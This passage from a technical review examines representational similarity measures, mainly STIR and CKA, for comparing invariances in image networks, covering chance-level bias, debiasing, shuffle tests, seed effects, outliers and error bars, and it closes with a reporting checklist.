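Sets of transformers did worse. The standard transformers produced late-layer images that looked unnatural and that other networks failed to recognise. The robust ones produced natural-looking images, but other networks recognised these poorly too. Lukas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that attention to the whole image preserves its general appearance but loses fine details that other networks rely on.

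Networks may be a poor substitute for people in judging the robust transformers. Lukas and colleagues describe some images as clearly identifiable to people even though the judging networks misclassified them. If they are right, the close agreement between people and networks that Feather and colleagues found does not extend to these images. But Lukas and colleagues report no experiment with human participants. They base their conclusion that convolutional sets produce more human-like images on their own inspection, the judging networks and nine automatic measures of image quality, including LPIPS.

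For their main results, Lukas and colleagues started with 31 networks and excluded those that had generated the images, which left around 25 judges. In a test that limited how far the search could alter the image, however, all 31 networks served as judges, including the generators, so those scores overstate how well the images transfer.

Even the main results included judges closely related to the generators. For example, robust versions of ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-B could judge images made with the standard versions. Another judge was trained to imitate a ResNet50 and a VGG19, architectures also used as generators.

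The mix of judges also favoured convolutional networks, as the collection contained 22 of them but only eight transformers. Leaving out the four networks of the standard convolutional set would leave 18 convolutional networks among 27 judges. Leaving out four transformers instead would leave 22 convolutional networks and only four transformers. If images transfer best within a family, the transformers' images would score lower for this reason alone. Separate averages for convolutional and transformer judges would show how much of the difference comes from the generators.

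In a further experiment, Lukas and colleagues drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks, mixing families, and matched middle layers for 80 images. They again excluded the generators from the judges. Recognition averaged 75 per cent. They then compared the sets that contained a given network with those that did not. The largest listed gains were for a robust Swin-B (12 percentage points) and a robust ViT-B (9 points), both transformers. But their text says transformers lowered performance, and none of the listed differences is negative. Either the list omits minus signs or the description is wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding a transformer helps or hurts.

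## Statistical caveats

STIR summarizes a target model's responses to many pairs of inputs as one number between 0 and 1. That number can be high even when the target treats the two inputs in each pair very differently, and low even when it treats them almost alike. Some of these errors come from linear CKA, and others from how experimenters construct the matched inputs.

### High scores for unequal representations

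STIR can be 1 even when the target model gives opposite outputs for the two inputs in every matched pair. Suppose the target has a single neuron that outputs 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and an experimenter gives it equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, along with their matched inputs. The target outputs −1 for every input matched to a cat and 1 for every input matched to a dog. For a single neuron, linear CKA is a squared correlation, and the correlation here is −1, so STIR is 1. STIR is also 1 with any number of neurons if $m_2(x') = -m_2(x)$, because CKA depends on dot products, in which the two minus signs cancel. This toy model and the others below are illustrations that don't come from any of the papers.

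A real network is unlikely to reverse its representations exactly, but it could plausibly shift them. Matched inputs that began as static may all retain some of it. If this static adds the same vector to the target's representation of every matched input, STIR is still 1, however long that vector is. STIR is also 1 if the target's representation of each matched input is a tenth of its representation of the corresponding original. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns that high CKA between two layers of a network shows that they preserve a similar geometry, but does not establish that one is an identity mapping of the other.

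A simple remedy is to measure the distance between the target's two representations in each pair, and divide it by the distance between random pairs of originals:

$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert m_2(x_i) - m_2(x'_i)\rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \lVert m_2(x_i) - m_2(x_j)\rVert_2^2}$$

$D$ is 0 only if the target represents every matched input exactly like its original. It is 1 if a matched input is typically as far from its original as another random photograph. In the cat and dog example, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is about 2, because about half of all random pairs contain one animal of each kind. $D$ is therefore about 2, which correctly indicates strong disagreement.

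$D$ does not solve the problem of almost constant targets, since it is about 1 for the earlier target that outputs a constant plus a billionth of $x_3$. The unscaled distances would show that this target is almost constant, so they are worth reporting too.

An average can also hide which pairs disagree, but the distances for individual pairs show this directly. Comparing the target's two similarity tables row by row also gives each input a score for how well its relations to all the others are preserved. This pointwise similarity can identify matched inputs whose relations are poorly preserved, but it misses a reversal of signs, which leaves both tables unchanged.

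CKA can also be low for networks that compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA tends to zero for some such pairs. Duplicating neurons is enough to cause this, because it gives some features more weight than others. The problem affects ordinary CKA and inverted-image CKA, which compare two networks. It is less serious for STIR, because both tables come from the same neurons and equal representations always score 1 unless they are constant.

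### What unrelated representations score

A score of 0 sounds like the natural result for two unrelated sets of representations, but linear CKA usually gives more than that. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two tables of independent random numbers with $n$ rows and with $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns:

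$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P_1 P_2}{\sqrt{\big(P_1^2 + (n+1)P_1\big)\big(P_2^2 + (n+1)P_2\big)}}$$

If both tables have $d$ columns, this simplifies to $d/(n + d + 1)$.

| Neurons ($d$) | Inputs ($n$) | CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 512 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The excess comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, where each input is compared with itself. With many neurons and few inputs, these entries outweigh all the others, so both tables resemble the same diagonal matrix even if the representations are unrelated.

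The first row of the table matches the ResNet18 experiments, in which Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 images and a penultimate layer of 512 neurons. If chance were 0.34, the lowest STIR score for the mixed pair, 0.405, would be only a little above it. But the formula assumes that activations vary equally and independently in all 512 directions, which isn't true of a trained classifier.

What matters is the effective dimension, which one can measure with the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ be the variances of the representations along their principal directions. Then

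$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance give a participation ratio of 2, but if one has nine times the variance of the other, it is only 1.22. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA when the inputs of one table are randomly reordered:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A \, \mathrm{PR}_B}}{n - 1}$$

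For 1,000 samples of 512 independent Gaussian numbers, the participation ratio is about 338, which again gives a chance level of 0.34. If a classifier instead represents ten equally common classes as ten tight clusters, all equally far apart, the clusters vary equally in nine directions. The participation ratio is then 9 and the chance level is 0.009. The late layers of a trained ResNet18 are probably closer to this second case, but Nanda and colleagues do not report the effective dimension, so the exact chance level of their scores is unknown.

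Chance levels also complicate comparisons between layers or between networks of different sizes. An early convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of activations and a late one a few hundred, so part of any drop in STIR with depth could come from a drop in the chance level.

The bias remains when two representations are related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that if two representations share part of their signal, the measured CKA for a fixed number of inputs tends to 1 as the representations get wider. In their Gaussian model, when the true CKA is 0.25, a direct calculation with 512 neurons and 1,000 inputs gives an expected score of about 0.50.

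### Debiasing and shuffling

Debiased CKA corrects for chance by leaving out the diagonals. The numerator of CKA is an estimate of a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. An unbiased estimate is then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

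The last two terms do the centring. Debiased CKA is $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K, L)$ divided by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L, L)$. Shi and colleagues show that its average over random reorderings is exactly zero, whatever the effective dimension, and that its typical deviation is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs and 0.014 for 100. The score can therefore be slightly negative.

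Debiasing CKA can change a conclusion. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with MEG and fMRI brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. With ordinary CKA, the MEG recordings seemed to resemble the networks, but the score was just as high after shuffling which recording belonged to which picture. The fMRI score was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was zero for MEG and for all the shuffled data, and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI.

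Debiased CKA is still somewhat biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They propose measuring the squared distance between the two centred similarity tables instead, which can be estimated without bias. The estimator's error shrinks as the number of inputs and neurons grows, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. This distance, applied to the two tables in STIR, would reveal a target that responds to matched inputs at a tenth of the proper strength, but not one that reverses the sign of every response.

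Shuffling works for any similarity score. For STIR, the experimenter would keep the originals in order, randomly reassign the matched inputs to them and recompute the score, perhaps 200 times. Gröger and colleagues turn such a set of scores into a threshold $\tau$, usually set so that at most 5 per cent of unrelated pairs would exceed it, and rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

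Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. The mixed pair's STIR of 0.405 would become 0.10 with a threshold of 0.34, but 0.40 with a threshold of 0.01. How to interpret that result therefore depends on a baseline that is easy to compute once the matched inputs exist.

### Picking the best layer

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. For two networks with 12 layers each, that is the highest of 144 scores. Even if the networks are unrelated, one of those scores will probably be well above the chance average, and deeper networks make this more likely because they produce more scores. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the highest score, after each shuffle.

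The correction has been applied to tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Linear CKA between image and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

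Shi and colleagues object that this correction can itself distort a trend. Suppose the best-matching layers of a small pair of networks score 0.50 and the threshold is 0.10. A larger pair scores 0.55, but one of its other layers has such a high effective dimension that the threshold rises to 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.44 for the small pair and 0.36 for the larger one, so the larger pair looks less similar, even though its best layers match better and might have a low chance level themselves. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared language models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA with size kept its sign.

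It is safest to choose the layers before looking at any scores. Nanda and colleagues did their main comparisons at the penultimate layer, so those comparisons avoid the problem of choosing layers by their scores.

### How seeds change the score

As in the three-coordinate example, STIR depends on how much the seeds vary. A simpler case makes the remedies easier to compare. Let the reference output $x_1$ and the target output $x_1 + x_2$, where both coordinates of the originals are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The seeds $(s_1, s_2)$ are also independent with mean 0, but have variance $v$. Matching replaces $s_1$ with $x_1$ and leaves $s_2$ alone. STIR is then the squared correlation between $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + s_2$:

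$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{2(1 + v)}$$

The score is 0.5 when all the seeds are identical, 0.25 when they vary as much as the originals, and 0.05 when their variance is 9. It falls because the seeds add variation that the target responds to and the reference does not, which masks the part that the matching got right. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar effect for ordinary CKA. Adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the original representation and $P$ is the number of inputs.

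Experimenters use quite different seeds. Nanda and colleagues' noise has about 33 times the variance of Feather and colleagues' faint noise. The stability of STIR across random seeds from one distribution doesn't show how fainter or stronger noise would affect it.

The pointwise measure $D$ depends on the seeds too. In this example it is $(1+v)/4$, which rises from 0.25 to 2.5 as $v$ goes from 0 to 9. A measure that also takes account of where the search began avoids this. Let $s_i$ be the seed of the $i$th matched input, and define

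$$P = \frac{\sum_i \lVert m_2(x'_i) - m_2(x_i)\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert m_2(x'_i) - m_2(x_i)\rVert_2^2 + \sum_i \lVert m_2(x'_i) - m_2(s_i)\rVert_2^2}$$

$P$ is 0 if the target represents each matched input like its original, and 1 if it represents each one like its seed. In the example, both sums average $1 + v$ per input, so $P$ is 0.5 for every $v$. This value is sensible because the target depends equally on a coordinate that the matching fixed and one it left alone. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues asked people much the same question in their forced-choice survey.

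In a real network, $P$ would not be completely independent of the seeds. A value near 0.5 can mean either that the target responds to half of what the matching changed, or that its representations of the matched inputs resemble neither those of the originals nor those of the seeds. The two unscaled distances distinguish these cases, since both are very large in the second.

### Imperfect matches

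A low STIR score might also mean that the reference model never represented the two inputs alike. Suppose the reference outputs $(x_1, 0.01x_2)$ and the target outputs $(x_1, x_2)$. Both models keep both coordinates, so a perfect match would give a STIR of 1. But the reference responds so weakly to the second coordinate that gradient descent on the squared loss corrects it 10,000 times more slowly than the first. If the seeds vary as much as the originals and the search stops when the first coordinate matches but the second has hardly moved, the relative distance in the reference is only about 0.014, or 37 decibels. That looks like an excellent match, yet STIR is 0.5.

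Whether this is an error depends on the claim. With a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.02, the reference treats most of these inputs as the same and the target does not. But the score does not measure strict invariances, and a longer search would give a higher score.

Running the matched inputs back through the reference and computing CKA on its representations is a useful check, but it isn't sufficient. In this example, the score would be very close to 1 because the unmatched coordinate barely affects the reference. Recording STIR at several points during the search and plotting it against $\delta$ would be more informative. If STIR is still rising when the search stops, imperfect matching is part of the explanation. Nanda and colleagues don't report how close their matches were, so readers can't tell how much imperfect matching contributed to the scores of about 0.6 for standard networks. Comparing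 matched pairs with random natural pairs, as Feather and colleagues did, would at least rule out searches that failed badly.

### Controls of the same size

Even when the reference model represents two inputs identically, the target may represent them differently, possibly because it responds oddly to any image that contains static. Conversely, if the two inputs barely differ, nearly any target will represent them alike.

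A size-matched control addresses both problems. For each pair, the experimenter measures the distance between $x$ and $x'$, adds a random change of the same size to $x$, and runs the result through the target. The ratio $R$ is the target's average squared response to the changes from $x$ to $x'$, divided by its average squared response to the random changes. In the example of the two-coordinate reference that outputs $x_1$, with seeds of variance 1, the changes from $x$ to $x'$ alter only $x_2$, while the random changes alter both coordinates equally on average.

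| Target output | Response to matched change | Response to random change | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A ratio well below 1 is evidence that the target specifically shares the reference's invariances. A ratio of 1 means that changes the reference ignores affect the target as much as other changes do, and a ratio of 2 means that the target is especially sensitive to the changes the reference ignores. McNeal and Ratan Murty used shuffled noise for the same purpose.

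Adding random changes to the original doesn't control for the effect of starting from static. A photograph with static added still contains the photograph, whereas a matched input that began as static may contain little that anyone would recognise, even if both are equally far from the original. Repeating the test with photographs as seeds would help, because a low score with both kinds of seed would be harder to attribute to static.

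Untrained networks provide another baseline. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between the normal network and each of the others was fairly high in the early layers, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. If an untrained target also gets a high STIR score at some layer, a high score for a trained target there is weak evidence that the two networks learned the same invariances.

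### A few inputs can decide the score

Suppose a target represents 999 of 1,000 matched inputs exactly like their originals and sends the last one very far away. STIR should arguably be about 0.999. Davari and colleagues derived what happens to linear CKA when a single point moves further and further from the rest. For a point $i$ that moves, with all representations centred, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\lVert r_i \rVert_2^2}{\text{average of } \lVert r \rVert_2^2} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

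where $r_i$ is the point's original position. For a point of typical length, 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 9, the score falls to 0.003. Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect using a trained network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, although the point had to move a long way before the score became low.

Moving a whole class has a similar effect over shorter distances. Davari and colleagues shifted one class's representations away from the others in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA fell quickly towards zero, although the same linear classifier could still correctly label more than 90 per cent of both the original and the shifted representations. A target that exaggerated its response to one class of matched inputs could therefore have a low STIR score while labelling all of them correctly.

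Extreme inputs can also raise a score. If the same input is extreme in both tables, its contribution outweighs everything else, and CKA is close to 1 even if the tables differ on the other 999 inputs. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced high CKA between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points with similar characteristics.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA's dependence on a principal component grows with the square of that component's variance, so a component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. In a related measure, normalised Bures similarity, the dependence grows linearly with the variance.

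People can exploit these weaknesses deliberately. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to have high CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs as they were, and accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent. The network met the target largely by moving its representations of some images in one class far away from the rest. They also made the chart of CKA scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. A developer who had to reach a minimum STIR score could presumably do something similar. Davari and colleagues note that such distortions need not occur in every application, and they recommend using several measures instead of rejecting CKA.

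To check whether a few inputs dominate the score, an experimenter can remove the inputs whose representations have the largest norms and recompute it. The median distance between paired representations also helps, because one extreme pair barely affects it. Measures based on nearest neighbours are also less sensitive to extreme points, because they depend on the order of distances, not their size.

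### Which images the score describes

The mix of classes in a batch affects STIR. For example, suppose a target has one neuron that outputs $3c + w$, where $c$ depends on the image's class and $w$ on details such as pose, each with variance 1. Matching preserves the class but replaces $w$ with an unrelated value. Across all classes, the squared correlation between the outputs for the original and matched inputs is $(9/10)^2$, so STIR is 0.81. Within one class, $c$ is constant and STIR is 0. The high score for the mixed batch shows only that the target's output still reflects the class of each matched input.

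The ten classes in CIFAR-10 account for much of the variation in a classifier's late layers, so a STIR score may partly reflect agreement about class. Computing STIR separately for each class would show how much of the agreement concerns anything else. Gröger and colleagues also recommend restricted shuffles for grouped inputs, for example within each group. If an experimenter shuffles matched inputs only among images of the same class, the baseline includes whatever similarity the classes produce, and a score above it indicates that the target also preserves some differences within classes.

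Two networks can also look alike because both preserve similarities already present in the pixels. According to Gröger and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2022) proposed a regression-based correction that removes this effect from CKA. A correction for STIR would have to account for two sets of pixels, because the matched inputs have their own statistics.

Results from one dataset do not necessarily hold for others, as Klabunde and colleagues found when they compared robust networks on ordinary images. The number of images also matters. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA, including the linear one, stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images, or ten per class. A version that focuses on very close neighbours needed 30,000. CIFAR-10 has far fewer classes, so 1,000 images may be enough, but an experimenter should check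 by computing the score on subsets of increasing size.

### What the error bars cover

A STIR score would change if we used a different sample of images or different seeds, or if we retrained either network from new starting weights. An error bar covers only the uncertainty from the factors that varied between repetitions.

Nanda and colleagues' main comparison apparently did not vary the networks between repeated measurements. Suppose repeated measurements of one pair differ by about 0.01, but pairs trained from different starting weights differ by 0.05. Averaging five measurements of one pair reduces the measurement error to 0.0045, but the uncertainty about the training method stays at 0.05 unless more pairs are trained.

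When a study attributes a low score to a difference between two networks, such as their architecture, the natural benchmark is the score between copies of the same network that differ only in their starting weights. Two standard copies of ResNet18 scored only about 0.6 with each other. A score of 0.55 between two different architectures would then be no evidence that architecture matters, unless copies of each architecture scored higher with each other.

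An experimenter can estimate the uncertainty from the choice of images by resampling the images and recomputing the score, keeping each original with its matched input. Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, for their distance. They also recommend resampling the brain cells or units when the networks are small samples of them. They warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero, where a shuffling test is better.

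Studies of many networks have a further problem, because pairs that share a network are not independent. Seven networks form 21 pairs, and each network belongs to six of them. Suppose the score for networks $i$ and $j$ is $\mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$, where $a_i$ captures how similar network $i$ tends to be to the others, $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair, and all these terms are independent with variance 1. The average over the 21 pairs has a variance of

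$$\frac{4}{7} + \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.62$$

Treating the pairs as independent would give $3/21$, or about 0.14, and make the standard error less than half its true size.

Klabunde and colleagues compared each pair of networks twice on inverted images, so seven architectures yield up to 42 scores at each level of robustness, and one unusual network would affect 12 of them. Many of the 219 layers in Feather and colleagues' comparison of people and networks also came from the same networks. The number of networks is therefore a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of scores. Recomputing the trend with each network left out in turn shows whether the result depends on any single network.

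### What a study should report

Even the name "CKA" is not specific enough for someone to reproduce a score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that implementations differ in how they measure similarity between inputs, whether they correct for bias, and whether they report a cosine or an angle, and that they give different results for the same data. A study of shared invariance should state:

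- the exact version of CKA, preferably debiased, and the number of images;
- the layer of each model, whether the experimenter chose it in advance, and its effective dimension;
- the distribution of the seeds, with scores for at least one other distribution;
- how closely the inputs match in the reference model, compared with random pairs of natural inputs;
- the score after shuffling the pairs, both across the whole batch and within classes;
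- the spread of pointwise distances in the target, and how often the two models give a matched input the same label;
- the target's response to random changes of the same size, and the scores for untrained networks and for copies with different starting weights;
- how many networks the experimenter trained independently, and what varied between the runs behind each error bar.
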